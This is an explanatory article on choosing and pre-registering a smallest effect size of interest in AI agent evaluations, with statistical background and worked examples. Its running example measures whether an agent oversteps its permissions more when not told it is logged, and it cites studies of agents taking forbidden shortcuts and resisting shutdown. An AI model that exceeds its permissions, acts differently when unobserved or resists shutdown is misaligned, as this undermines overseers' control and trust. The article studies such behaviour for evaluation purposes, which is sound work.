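# Setting a smallest effect size of interest in pre-registered AI evaluations, and what to do when the sample is too small to test it

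## What a smallest effect size of interest is and why it is fixed in advance

The smallest effect size of interest (SESOI, or "the threshold") is the smallest difference between two conditions that researchers would treat as important, chosen on grounds other than the results. In evaluations of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages), it is often a difference in how often an agent breaks a rule under two sets of instructions. Most statistical tests check only whether the two rates differ at all. With a threshold, researchers can also test whether the difference is large enough to act on or small enough to disregard.

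The idea of a smallest effect size of interest goes back at least to 1954, when the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann considered how to test whether two populations have the same mean. No finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. Hodges and Lehmann proposed testing whether the means differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest", as Lakens recounts in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. This quantity is also called the minimal important difference or the clinically significant difference. In *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) describe how psychologists can choose it and use it in an equivalence test, which researchers use to declare a difference negligible.

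### The statistical terms

An effect is the difference that a change of condition makes to an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 15% of all the tasks it could face, and on 10% of them when its instructions include a reminder. The true effect of the reminder is then 5 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two rates. Researchers can't observe the true effect directly, so they run the agent on a sample of tasks and compute an estimate, which would differ with a different sample. A hundred studies of the same true effect would produce a hundred different estimates, according to MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide to reading studies of social programmes. This variation is called sampling error. The standard error measures its typical size and shrinks as the sample grows.

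*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes two imaginary trials that each compare two treatments and find a difference of exactly 3 units. The standard error is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, here about two standard errors either way, built by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies if the method's assumptions hold. It runs from about −0.9 to 6.9 in trial A and from about 1.0 to 5.0 in trial B. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the true effect were zero and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. It is 0.13 in trial A and 0.003 in trial B. Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is no higher than a cut-off, usually 0.05, that they are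 supposed to have fixed beforehand. At that cut-off, only trial B's result is statistically significant, although both trials found the same difference.

Power is the probability that a test gives a positive result when the true effect has a stated size. If a study has 80% power for a difference of 10 percentage points, and the true difference is 10 points, about 80 of every 100 such studies would produce a significant result. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two studies each have 80% power for a real effect, there is a 32% chance that one result will be significant and the other will not.

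### Four quantities that researchers confuse

The SESOI is easy to confuse with three other numbers because all four use the same units and appear in discussions of sample size.

| Quantity | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| SESOI | The smallest difference that would matter | A judgement about consequences or theory |
| Expected effect | The difference the researchers predict | Earlier studies, a theoretical model or a guess |
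| Observed effect | The difference in the data | The true effect plus sampling error |
| Minimum detectable effect (MDE) | The smallest true difference that the design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80% | Sample size, variability, significance cut-off and chosen power |

The smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) can differ from the effect a team expects. A team may predict that a reminder will cut an agent's violations by half and still care about a much smaller reduction. If it chooses a sample size to suit the prediction, the study will be informative about the prediction but may be useless for testing the smaller reduction. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) adds that because the true effect is unknown, a study sized for an expected effect has an unknown chance of detecting it, and that researchers tempted by a small sample tend to overestimate the effect. A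 study sized for the SESOI has a known error rate for any true effect at least that large. The SESOI may be subjective and disputed, but the sample size calculation based on it does not depend on a correct prediction.

The comparison with the threshold has to include the confidence interval, because the observed effect is subject to sampling error. If the threshold is 5 points, the true difference could be below it when the observed difference is 6, or above it when the observed difference is 3.

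Confusing the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) with the minimum detectable effect (MDE) does the most damage, because their names are similar but they have different bases. The SESOI is a judgement about what matters, while the MDE is a property of the design. If researchers double the number of tasks, only the MDE falls. If they learn that each violation does more harm than they had thought, the SESOI may fall, but the MDE stays the same. Researchers can start with a SESOI and calculate the sample they need, or start with the sample they can get and calculate what effect it would detect, as the textbook section *Using power analysis* describes. They confuse the two quantities when they do the second calculation and present the result as a judgement about what matters.

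Even good practical guidance can blur the line between the smallest effect that matters and the smallest effect an experiment can detect. Spotify's *effect sizes*, a documentation page for software that runs product experiments, describes the minimum detectable effect (MDE) as the smallest effect the experimenter wants to be able to detect, and as a trade-off between what is relevant to the business and what is practically measurable. It advises increasing the MDE if the required sample is unrealistically large. The larger MDE correctly describes what a smaller experiment can detect, but the smallest effect relevant to the business has not changed. An experimenter who records only the MDE has no record of the gap between the two.

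A subtler mistake is to suppose that an observed effect smaller than the MDE cannot be significant. MDRC devotes its guide to this one. In a large sample with the usual cut-off, an estimate is significant once it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, while the MDE at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate about 70% as large as the MDE will therefore be significant. In trial B, with its standard error of 1, any observed difference above roughly 2 units counts as significant, yet a true difference of 2 units would produce a significant result only about half the time. The MDE concerns true effects and how reliably a design picks them up. It is no cut-off for results. (Lakens uses the name "minimal statistically detectable effect" for the smallest observed effect that would be significant, which is a different quantity from the MDE in spite of the name.)

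### What a significance test leaves open

An example in Lakens's chapter on equivalence testing covers both common misreadings. Researchers ask participants to carry heavy boxes to tire them, and want to be sure that this has not also changed their mood. With 15 people in each group, the tired group's mean mood score is 0.32 of a scale point lower, with a p-value of 0.42. The researchers consider half a scale point large enough to matter, and the 90% confidence interval (the usual width for an equivalence test) runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the data are still compatible with a fall in mood of half a point, or even nine tenths. Many papers would report that mood did not differ, but the result is inconclusive because it neither establishes a difference nor rules out one as large as the SESOI.

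Now suppose the researchers had observed the same means and spread with 200 people in each group. The p-value drops to 0.003, so the difference is highly significant. The interval narrows to between −0.498 and −0.142, just inside the half-point threshold, so the equivalence test barely rejects a difference that large (p = 0.048). Mood did change, but by an amount the researchers had said was too small to care about. The estimate was 0.32 both times, and only the sample size differed. A reader who looked at significance alone would have wrongly concluded that nothing happened in the smaller sample and that something important happened in the larger one.

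Several non-significant results do not add up to evidence of no effect. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, but a standard method of combining them gives an overall p-value of 0.01. Showing people intervals helps somewhat. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that respondents who see results as confidence intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

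A SESOI also makes it possible for a prediction to fail. If a team predicts only that a notice will reduce violations, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage point would count as success, and no affordable study could rule it out. After any null result, the team could reply that the effect must be a little smaller than the study could detect. A SESOI commits the team to an effect size whose absence would count against the prediction. Lakens regards this as its main scientific benefit, alongside the practical benefit of helping researchers plan sample sizes.

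### Why the threshold comes before the results

Pre-registration means making a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, design and analysis before the data exist. For example, a team might deposit a file in a public registry on Monday, stating which tasks it will run and how large a difference it will treat as important, and start the agent on Tuesday. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for extending the practice to AI agents because such experiments are so cheap to rerun. The paper's template includes a place for the decision rule and gives a minimum effect size as one example of what to enter.

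The threshold should be recorded before the results are in, because afterwards a researcher can choose one that gives the answer they want. In trial B, for example, the interval ran from about 1.0 to 5.0 units. A researcher who had seen it could report an important effect by setting the smallest difference that matters at 0.9 units, or a negligible effect by setting it at 5.1, and could probably find a plausible reason for either choice.

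The same thing happens with real data. The textbook section *Equivalence tests* analyses an experiment on whether a change of mood affects people's ability to inhibit an action. With a threshold of 0.2 on a standardised scale, the result for mood is undecided, while participants' deprivation scores show an association which the textbook interprets as big enough to matter. The section then invites readers to rerun the analysis with a threshold of 0.6. Both mood and the deprivation scores now count as equivalent to no effect, although the data have not changed.

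Choosing the threshold after seeing the results can bias it in either direction. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, warn that researchers who choose late may drift towards a smaller threshold, so that the effect they found exceeds it. A developer who hopes to show that a change to an agent is harmless has an incentive to choose a larger one. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, point out that if the range that counts as negligible is too wide, a claim of equivalence means nothing. Riesthuis and Cribbie examined 60 thresholds from psychology experiments that tested whether an effect exceeded a SESOI. Researchers had set 44 of them before the study and 6 afterwards, and the timing of the other 10 was unclear.

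Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, object to starting from a fixed threshold because researchers can rarely justify one objectively. Researchers are then left with a formal guarantee about a number they cannot defend. Koobs and Koning would rather report the bound that the data support, for instance that the true effect is below 7 points with 95% confidence, and let each decision maker use it. They acknowledge the standard reply that if researchers take the bound from the data and then test against it, the test succeeds by construction, and Ng calculated in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would succeed only half the time. They answer that such a bound should not be treated as a test.

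That seems right, and such a bound is worth reporting in any evaluation, but a threshold is still needed. Someone who learns that the effect is below 7 points must still decide whether 7 points is tolerable, and that decision is open to the same bias if it is made after the result is known. Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed threshold suits a decision that depends only on which side of a line the effect falls, and they note that medical regulators still require one in advance. Many evaluations of AI agents inform roughly this kind of decision, such as whether to release a model or rely on a safeguard.

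### A running example

In this invented example, a team wants to know whether an AI agent behaves differently when it has been told that its actions are logged. The team runs the agent twice on each of 60 tasks, once with a notice about the logging and once without. For each run, it records whether the agent acted outside its permissions, for instance by opening a file it had no authority to read.

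In this paired design, the agent attempts the same tasks under both conditions, and the team compares the outcomes task by task. On many tasks the outcomes will match, because the agent stays within its permissions both times or oversteps them both times. A task whose outcomes differ is called discordant. The team expects 20% of tasks to be discordant. That figure is a forecast of how much the outcomes will vary, not of the effect, because a task on which the agent oversteps only without the notice cancels one on which it oversteps only with the notice.

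The team's smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is 5 percentage points. Before running anything, the team wrote down that it will treat the notice's effect as mattering if the rate of violations changes by at least that much in either direction. There is no observed effect yet, but the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is already determined by the number of tasks, the expected disagreement and the error rates the team is willing to accept, even if nobody has calculated it.

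The team chose the 5-point threshold by considering the consequences of violations, but it probably used 60 tasks because that was how many it had. Sixty tasks may therefore be too few to detect a 5-point difference. If they are, the study would most likely be unable to distinguish a change the team considers important from no change.

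## Choosing the threshold

Researchers who set a threshold of 5 percentage points need to explain why they chose 5 and not 3 or 10, and why they chose percentage points and not some other unit. The six main justifications researchers give for the number are, from strongest to weakest, a decision that the result will inform, theory, the reactions of the people affected, earlier studies, convention and the available budget.

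### Decisions, theories and the people affected

When an evaluation informs a decision, the natural threshold is the smallest difference that would change it. Riesthuis and Cribbie describe this as a cost-benefit analysis of a change in a particular setting. For a study of whether alcohol impairs eyewitness memory, they suggest a threshold of one correctly remembered detail, because a smaller difference might not matter in a legal case.

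In the 60-task example, suppose the team usually tests agents with the logging notice but will deploy this one without it, on 2,000 tasks a month. An engineer needs about an hour to investigate and undo each violation. If the notice changes the violation rate by 5 points, the team's tests will mispredict the engineers' workload by 100 hours a month. Suppose the engineers have exactly 100 hours to spare. A smaller error would not alter the plan, but a larger one would force the team to hire someone or restrict the agent. The threshold is the workload that would change the decision, divided by the workload if every task led to a violation:

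100 hours ÷ (2,000 tasks × 1 hour) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The inputs may be poor guesses, but they are written down, so a reader with better estimates can replace them. At 20,000 tasks a month, the same calculation gives a threshold of half a point. If one violation in a hundred deletes a customer's data, an average of one hour per violation badly understates the harm. The team might also set a larger threshold for overstating the number of violations than for understating it, since overstating it only leaves the engineers with spare time.

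If a theory predicts a minimum effect size, researchers can use that as the threshold without having to judge how bad a violation is. Few theories of agent behaviour are that specific. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the idea that agents resist shutdown or acquire resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. This idea implies that an agent will take a forbidden shortcut more often when the shortcut is useful, but it doesn't predict how much more often.

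Sometimes a team can derive a threshold by considering where its theory applies. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to guess an average effect on people, and the same reasoning applies to tasks. If X is the effect where the treatment works as intended, and effects under real conditions range from zero to X, they average about half of X. If the treatment also does nothing in half of the cases, the overall average falls to a quarter of X. So if the team's theory implies that the notice will cut violations by at least 20 points on tasks where it works as intended, the average reduction over all tasks should be at least 5 points.

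That result depends heavily on the share of cases with no effect. Gelman and colleagues suggest 50% as a default for direct interventions in medicine and social science, but 90% for marketing, where most people ignore the intervention. At 90%, the same theory gives a threshold of 1 point. They designed the method to predict effects, so its result is a threshold only if the 20 points is the smallest effect the theory allows.

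An anchor is the smallest change that the people affected notice or act on. In psychology, researchers can ask participants whether they feel better or worse and compare their answers with the changes in their scores. Riesthuis and Cribbie call this method viable but warn that it takes extensive work, such as a pilot study. In the 60-task example, the people affected include the staff who review the agent's logs. The team could show them pairs of monthly logs with different violation rates and ask whether each difference would make them want the agent changed. If most reviewers would act on a difference of 6 points and few on a difference of 4, the anchor is about 5.

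An anchor comes from someone other than the researchers, so they can less easily adjust it to favour the result they want. But people can overlook what harms them. A reviewer might miss one extra leaked password in 2,000 tasks and complain about a dozen harmless oversteps. When reviewers are unavailable, a team can ask a panel of experts to agree on a number, which Riesthuis and Cribbie regard as more feasible. The experts still need reasons for their number, usually based on consequences or theory.

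### Earlier studies, conventions and budgets

A team that repeats an earlier study can base its threshold on that study's design. Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" approach sets the threshold at the effect size that the earlier study had a 33% chance of detecting. If a larger study rules out an effect that large, the earlier result was weak evidence even if a smaller effect exists, because the earlier study was too small to detect it reliably.

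Suppose an earlier team had tested the logging notice on 40 tasks, 20% of them discordant. It would have had a 33% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points, so 11 points becomes the threshold. Anyone can repeat the calculation without making a judgement about harm, but for that reason it cannot show that 11 points matters. If the earlier team had used four times as many tasks, the threshold would have been half as large.

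Researchers more often use the effect found in an earlier study as their threshold. Riesthuis and Cribbie advise against this because an effect found in one setting does not establish what would matter in another. Gelman and colleagues add that published effects tend to be too large, since significant results are more likely to be published, and that pilot studies are too noisy to help. They imagine a pilot with 100 patients in each group, in which 94% survive with a treatment and 90% without it. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 12. A team that adopted 4 points as its threshold could easily have got 0 or 8 if it had run the pilot again.

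Conventional sizes require even less knowledge of the problem. The psychologist Jacob Cohen labelled a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of 0.2 "small". This is the difference divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual outcomes vary. A team that always uses 0.2 can at least show that it did not pick the number to suit its results. But Riesthuis and Cribbie object that such benchmarks ignore context, and that an effect Cohen would call small can be important. Gelman and colleagues warn that conventional sizes can be "wildly optimistic" predictions of what a study will find in fields where improvements come in small steps.

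If the agent in the 60-task example oversteps its permissions on 20% of tasks, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8, or 40 percentage points. Cohen's small effect, 0.2 standard deviations, is then 8 points. This calculation uses no information about what the agent does or how much harm a violation causes.

Some teams set the threshold at the smallest effect they can detect with the sample they can afford. With 60 tasks, 20% of them discordant, this minimum detectable effect (MDE) is around 16 points. The MDE depends on the design, not on which effects matter, so a team that raises its threshold to match it is no longer testing for the smallest effect it cares about.

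The same 60-task study could therefore have a threshold anywhere from 1 to 16 points. If its plan gives the number without the reason for choosing it, readers cannot tell which kind of threshold it is.

### Percentage points, ratios and standard deviations

A difference in percentage points converts directly to a count. Five points means 50 more or 50 fewer violations per 1,000 tasks, whatever the base rate (the rate without the intervention). Percentage points suit decisions where every violation does about the same harm. They are less useful for judging how much the agent's behaviour has changed.

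| Base rate | After a 5-point rise | New rate ÷ old rate | After a 5-point fall | 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 3.5 | Impossible | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 15% | 8 points |
| 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 45% | 10 points |

A rise of 5 points is a modest change from a base rate of 50%, but from 2% it more than triples the number of violations. A fall of 5 points from 2% is impossible, so a notice that eliminated every violation would count as having a negligible effect. The team in the 60-task example avoids this problem if its forecast that 20% of tasks will be discordant is right. The share of discordant tasks cannot exceed the sum of the two violation rates, and two rates near 2% add up to only about 4%.

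Low base rates are a practical problem, and they can differ sharply within one study. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through seven office-style tasks in which an agent could take a shortcut, usually a forbidden one. The agents took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases. They took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. A rise of 5 percentage points would increase the Gemini models' rate by less than a third but more than triple the rate of the others. Blocking the official way to complete the task raised the overall rate by 15.7 points compared with the baseline, which would exceed almost any threshold on either scale.

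A team can set the threshold as a ratio, such as a doubling or halving of the violation rate. Ratios may carry over better than percentage-point differences from tests to ordinary use, because evaluators often choose tasks that tempt an agent to misbehave. A notice that halves violations from 20% to 10% in such a test might plausibly halve them from 0.2% to 0.1% in deployment, where a fall of 10 points would be impossible. But a ratio doesn't show the amount of harm, and it is unstable when events are rare. In a study of 60 tasks, going from one violation to two doubles the rate. A team whose decision depends on the number of violations should probably use percentage points and state the base rate it expects, so that readers can calculate the ratio.

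Riesthuis and Cribbie recommend raw units over standardized ones because raw units are easier to interpret and do not depend on how much the outcomes vary, though standardized units are convenient when the original scale has no obvious meaning, as with the total score on a questionnaire. Dependence on variation is a particular problem for language models, because a model can produce nearly the same output every time. Suppose a grader scores an agent's reports from 0 to 100, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across repeated runs. A threshold of 0.2 standard deviations is then 0.1 points, so a change from 80.0 to 80.2 would count as important. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, might increase the standard deviation to 10 points and the threshold to 2 points. The same change would then count as negligible, even though it would matter just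 as much to readers of the reports.

In a paired design, a team can divide by the standard deviation of the outcomes, as in the table, or by that of the task-by-task differences, which depends on the share of discordant tasks. When 20% of tasks are discordant, 0.2 standard deviations of the differences is about 9 points, but when 1% are, it is about 2. Using the differences would therefore give a very consistent agent a much stricter threshold than an erratic one, for reasons unrelated to harm.

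### Thresholds in three studies from 2026

An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, ran into this problem when comparing about 1,000 maths questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with questions written by two language models. The same two models rated every question from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria. Differences of up to 0.2 standard deviations counted as negligible. On grammar and fluency, the OpenAI model gave the original questions an average of 4.90 and both generated sets 4.98. A student or teacher would probably not notice this 0.08-point difference, but it was too large to pass the equivalence test, presumably because ratings so close to the maximum hardly vary.

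An chose 0.2 because researchers conventionally regard smaller differences as trivial. An considered a bound of 0.3 too lenient and said that 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. The claim about sample size is only partly right. By the usual formula, an equivalence test with a bound of 0.1 standard deviations of the paired differences needs about 860 pairs for 80% power if the true difference is zero, and An had 966 matched questions for one rater and 986 for the other.

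A criterion counted as equivalent only if three separate comparisons all passed, which takes a larger sample than one comparison does. A second analysis compared the sets without matching and would have needed about 1,700 questions per set, more than the 1,071 multiple-choice questions in the original bank. The bank was therefore large enough to test the stricter bound in a single matched comparison, but not in the other analyses. The size of the bank doesn't affect which differences between exam questions matter to students.

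Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, set their threshold in raw units. They studied whether a coding agent solves more programming problems if it plans before starting work. Their main comparison under a tight limit on text covered 40 tasks, with six attempts per task in each condition, and they treated a difference of up to 10 percentage points either way as negligible. The margin appears in their internal protocol, but they report that the archived materials contain no rationale for it based on deployment costs or power.

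Without a planning stage, the agent solved 55.4% of its attempts, so a loss of 10 points means that it fails on nearly a fifth of the problems it would otherwise have solved. Many companies that rely on such an agent would not call this negligible. The observed loss was 10.0 points, exactly on the margin, so the equivalence test failed (p = 0.50), as it would have with any narrower margin. Judging by the width of the reported intervals, a margin of 20 points would probably have allowed Zhang and colleagues to declare the two methods equivalent. Without a rationale, readers cannot tell why the margin should be 10 points rather than 20.

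Khosravi and Huo (2026) set the most elaborate of the three thresholds in *PRIME*. PRIME is a system for agents that check records against an organization's requirements, for example to decide whether a report of a software flaw is ready for investigation. It blocks any conclusion that the completed checks do not support, and it can guide the agent towards checks that might support a stronger conclusion. Khosravi and Huo wanted to know whether this guidance makes a worthwhile difference. They scored each task from 0 to 100 by the strongest correct conclusion the agent reported, with 33.3 points for each of three levels.

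They calculated the threshold on development tasks, which they kept separate from the tasks in the final test. First they measured the gap between PRIME without guidance and a program that already knew which routes to a conclusion would succeed. The gap, 30.79 points, represents how much an agent could gain from perfect directions. They then set the threshold as the larger of 5.0 points and a fifth of the gap:

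max(5.0, 0.2 × 30.79) = 6.16 points.

Khosravi and Huo froze this number before they scored any run in the final test. (The 0.2 is a fraction of the gap and is unrelated to Cohen's 0.2 standard deviations.) The formula usefully relates the threshold to the improvement that is possible, and the 5-point minimum prevents a trivial gain from counting when there is little room to improve. But the judgement about how large a gain matters now depends on two constants, 5.0 and 0.2, and the statistical protocol includes no reason for choosing either.

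That judgement is easier to examine when the result is expressed in terms of the task. Each level is worth 33.3 points, so an average gain of 6.16 points is equivalent to reaching one level higher on 18% to 19% of tasks. An organization that reviews such records could say whether that improvement would be useful.

In the event, the precise number made no difference for the main model. Across eight combinations of task type and budget, guidance raised the score by between 14.4 and 24.0 points, and the lowest end of any 95% confidence interval was 10.1. Every threshold up to 10 points would have led to the same conclusion. (The equivalence test had less power than planned, and Khosravi and Huo drew no conclusion about equivalence.)

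### Missing justifications and the charge of arbitrariness

Unexplained thresholds are common in psychology too. The review by Riesthuis and Cribbie covers 60 thresholds from 42 articles that used minimum-effect tests, which check whether an effect exceeds the threshold. Of these thresholds, 43 had either no justification or one the review advises against: 17 had none, 15 were based on effect sizes in earlier research, 6 on benchmarks and 5 on subjective arguments.

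Twelve of the remaining 17 relied on previous research into the threshold itself. Two combined several approaches, one used a consensus method, one used small telescopes, and one used the effect from the study it was repeating. The review's table lists no threshold based on a cost-benefit analysis alone, although Riesthuis and Cribbie include that method in their recommendations. Some studies applied a single unexplained threshold to as many as 30 tests, whereas the review recommends a separate justification for each hypothesis.

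In a 2024 review by Marshall and colleagues, which Riesthuis and Cribbie summarize, only 23 of 122 studies that used equivalence tests justified their equivalence margin. Another 51 described the margin clearly without justifying it, 40 described it vaguely, and 8 did not describe it.

Critics can reasonably call every threshold arbitrary. Koobs and Koning object that researchers can rarely justify one objectively, and their objection applies to these counts. Even a careful team that settles on 5 points could usually have defended 4 or 6, and a rise of 5.1 points is barely more serious than a rise of 4.9.

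Riesthuis and Cribbie accept much of this. They write that a threshold may always be an approximation and that the right one may differ between contexts. They still want researchers to state a number and justify it so that others can refine it. In the 60-task example, an engineer might point out that undoing a violation takes three hours, not one. The team's formula would then give a threshold of 1.7 points, and everyone could see why it changed.

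An evaluation has a threshold in effect even if the team never states one. Suppose the team reports only whether the notice had a statistically significant effect, and 12 of its 60 tasks are discordant. By the standard exact test, at least 10 of the 12 must point the same way for the result to be significant. That is a net difference of 8 tasks, or 13 percentage points. Readers who take a non-significant result to mean "no difference" will dismiss anything smaller. They will in effect be using a 13-point threshold, which nobody will think to dispute because nobody chose it or wrote it down.

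Stating the threshold as a number makes it easier to challenge, but critics can challenge it fully only if the reasons for it are stated too. No record survives of the reasoning behind the planning study's 10-point margin, so a critic can propose a different margin but cannot show where the original reasoning went wrong.

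## Recording the threshold before the data exist

A written threshold protects a study only if the team cannot revise it, or the rest of the design, after seeing results. Such revision is unusually easy in experiments on AI agents, which Vaccaro compares with two other kinds of research in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but the cost of recruiting participants limits how many they can try. Conventional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and standard metrics leave few choices. In experiments on agents, another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can defensibly vary the model, the prompt, the temperature, the number of retries and the handling of refusals.

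Vaccaro ran one experiment in 2,430 ways to show how much the choice of setup matters. The experiment tested for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen just beforehand. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. Some of the spread is presumably sampling error, but a researcher who reports only the best result benefits from that too.

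Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues that the low cost is a reason to pre-register. Fixing the threshold in advance helps little if the prompt can still change. In the 60-task example, the team could reword its logging notice until the difference exceeded 5 points.

### A model entry

Besides the decision rule, Vaccaro's template requires the outcome and the statistical test for each analysis that tests a hypothesis. A team that wants to test its results against a SESOI needs to record somewhat more. The entry for the 60-task example could read:

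| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and unit | Whether the agent acts outside its permissions during a task. The effect is the violation rate with the logging notice minus the rate without it, in percentage points. |
| Threshold and reason | 5 points. On 2,000 tasks a month, at one hour per violation, a forecast that is wrong by 5 points would use up the engineers' 100 spare hours. |
| Direction | Two-sided: a rise and a fall of 5 points both matter. |
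| Tests and error rates | Difference from zero: exact test on the discordant tasks, two-sided, 5%. Comparison with the threshold: one-sided tests at 5% each, read from a 90% confidence interval. |
| Unit of analysis | The task. Each task contributes one pair of runs. |
| Planned sample | 60 tasks and 120 runs, with no additions after the first result. If a run crashes, the team repeats it once, then drops the task from both conditions. |
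| SESOI and MDE | SESOI: 5 points. MDE: about 16 points at 80% power, if 20% of tasks are discordant. |
| Agent and materials | Exact model version, sampling settings, task list and full text of both sets of instructions. |

The entry also needs a conclusion for every possible result, so that the team cannot choose a convenient reading later:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 90% interval entirely above 5 or entirely below −5 | The notice has an effect that matters. The team does not plan staffing from tests that include it. |
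| 90% interval entirely between −5 and 5 | The effect is negligible, even if it differs significantly from zero. The team relies on the tests. |
| Significant difference from zero, but the 90% interval includes 5 or −5 | The notice has an effect, but the study cannot tell whether it matters. |
| Anything else | Inconclusive. The team does not describe the notice as harmless. |

Anyone who reads the entry can see before the first run that the MDE is three times the SESOI.

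A threshold applies to one outcome measured on one scale. Cochran (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases*, tested whether an agent answers questions as well from a reorganized set of 709 wiki pages as from the original. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 8, and Cochran would accept a loss of up to 0.5 points in exchange for lower costs. The test was one-sided because only a loss mattered. The reorganized pages passed, with answers scoring 0.01 points higher and a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.26.

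The reorganized pages scored 0.18 points lower on correctness and completeness alone, with an interval from −0.33 to −0.05. That interval is within the margin of 0.5, but these criteria make up only half of the scale, and the pages fail against a proportional margin of 0.25. Cochran reports both readings. A team that expects to examine part of its scale can avoid this ambiguity by registering a threshold for that part as well.

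The unit of analysis can also change whether an effect exceeds the threshold. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) studied judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. It measured how much less often a judge repeats its verdict when the instruction is reworded than when it is identical, and treated a drop of less than 0.02 (2 percentage points) as unimportant. If each of the 25 judges counts as independent, the drop exceeds the threshold on all four grading tasks. But judges from one vendor share training data and methods, and seven of the 25 came from a single vendor. When the analysis grouped judges by vendor, the drop clearly exceeded the threshold on only two tasks. In the 60-task example, a team that ran every task ten times could make a similar mistake by treating 600 pairs of runs as 600 independent tasks.

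### Registries, commits and internal records

A team can lock its entry in a public registry, a time-stamped commit (a saved snapshot in a version-control system such as Git) or an internal record. These options require different amounts of trust from outsiders.

With a public registry, a third party holds the text and the date, so an outsider can confirm that the threshold existed by then. The outsider can't confirm that the team had run nothing beforehand. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest team could sign it anyway, but would risk its reputation.

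A study can also be registered without stating an effect size. The American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials has a field for the minimum detectable effect. Hua and Innes (2026), in *AI as an Agent*, registered a study there of how ChatGPT 5 makes choices for one person that also affect another. They plan to collect 20 to 60 responses per treatment, but their entry in that field contains no number, only the sentence "Sample size per treatment will be informed by power calculations."

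A rough MDE would have been easy to give. If the model faces a yes-or-no choice and chooses each answer half the time, a direct comparison of two treatments has an MDE of about 26 percentage points with 60 responses per treatment, and about 44 points with 20. The analysis plan may contain better numbers, but it is not public. The entry has no separate field for a SESOI, so even a researcher who completes every field may leave it out. Researchers can also update their entries, so a reader has to check which version came before the data. Hua and Innes registered theirs on the day the study was due to start and last changed it almost four months later.

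A commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so changing the files later produces a different identifier. The date is weaker evidence because it comes from the author's computer and the author can set it by hand. The author can also rewrite the whole history until someone else has a copy. A commit is therefore most convincing if the team publishes it immediately on a site that records when it arrived. A public history can also show the order of events. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues identify the commits that contain their plan, so readers can compare them with the commits that contain their results.

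Even a very thorough internal record can leave readers unable to verify when it was made. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when a newer version of a model replaces an older one as judge. They made a lock file for each of six stages before that stage's judges produced any output. Each lock contains hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file) of the prompts, settings and analysis code. They later released the locks along with 17 logged amendments and a list of every test, including the failures. A reader can use the hashes to confirm that the released files are the ones the team locked, but cannot confirm when the team locked them unless someone outside the team received the hashes at the time.

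A team can fix this with little effort by putting the hash in a public registry. This also helps when the tasks must stay secret, which is common in safety evaluations. Cochran withheld the questions and reference answers but registered their hashes, so anyone who later gets access can check that they are unchanged.

### What a pilot may decide

In the 60-task example, a pilot would give the team a good basis for expecting 20% of tasks to be discordant. A pilot can show how often outcomes differ between conditions, how much scores vary and whether the tasks are too easy or too hard. It can also show that the team is asking the wrong question. Cochran had planned to measure the money saved when an agent no longer has to load a large index. In the pilot, the agent never loaded the index, because it could guess from the question which page to read. Cochran made answer quality the main outcome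 instead and excluded the pilot data from the final analysis.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate even of these quantities. If 4 of 20 pilot tasks are discordant, the true share could plausibly be between 6% and 44%, which would put the MDE of a 60-task study at about 9 to 24 points. The team can register a rule for this in advance, such as doubling the number of tasks if more than 30% of pilot tasks are discordant. Vaccaro's template allows such staged plans if the team writes the rules before the pilot. One of its examples is switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

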